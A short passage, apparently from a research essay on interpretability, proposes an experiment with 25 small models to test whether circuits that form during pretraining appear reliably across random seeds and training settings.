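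Planted behaviours are also a special case, because their makers choose the training method and can easily change it. For circuits that develop during pretraining, nobody seems to have compared the effects of the seed and the other settings in the same experiment. Researchers could do this with 25 small models. If they vary only the seed and find the circuit in all 25, the lower bound of 0.89 holds for that exact recipe. If they also draw the learning rate, weight decay and dataset at random for each run, 25 successes give the same bound for the whole range of recipes they drew from, with no extra training. But if a few runs lack the circuit, either the settings or the seed could be responsible. Retraining those few with the same settings and new seeds would help to distinguish the two.
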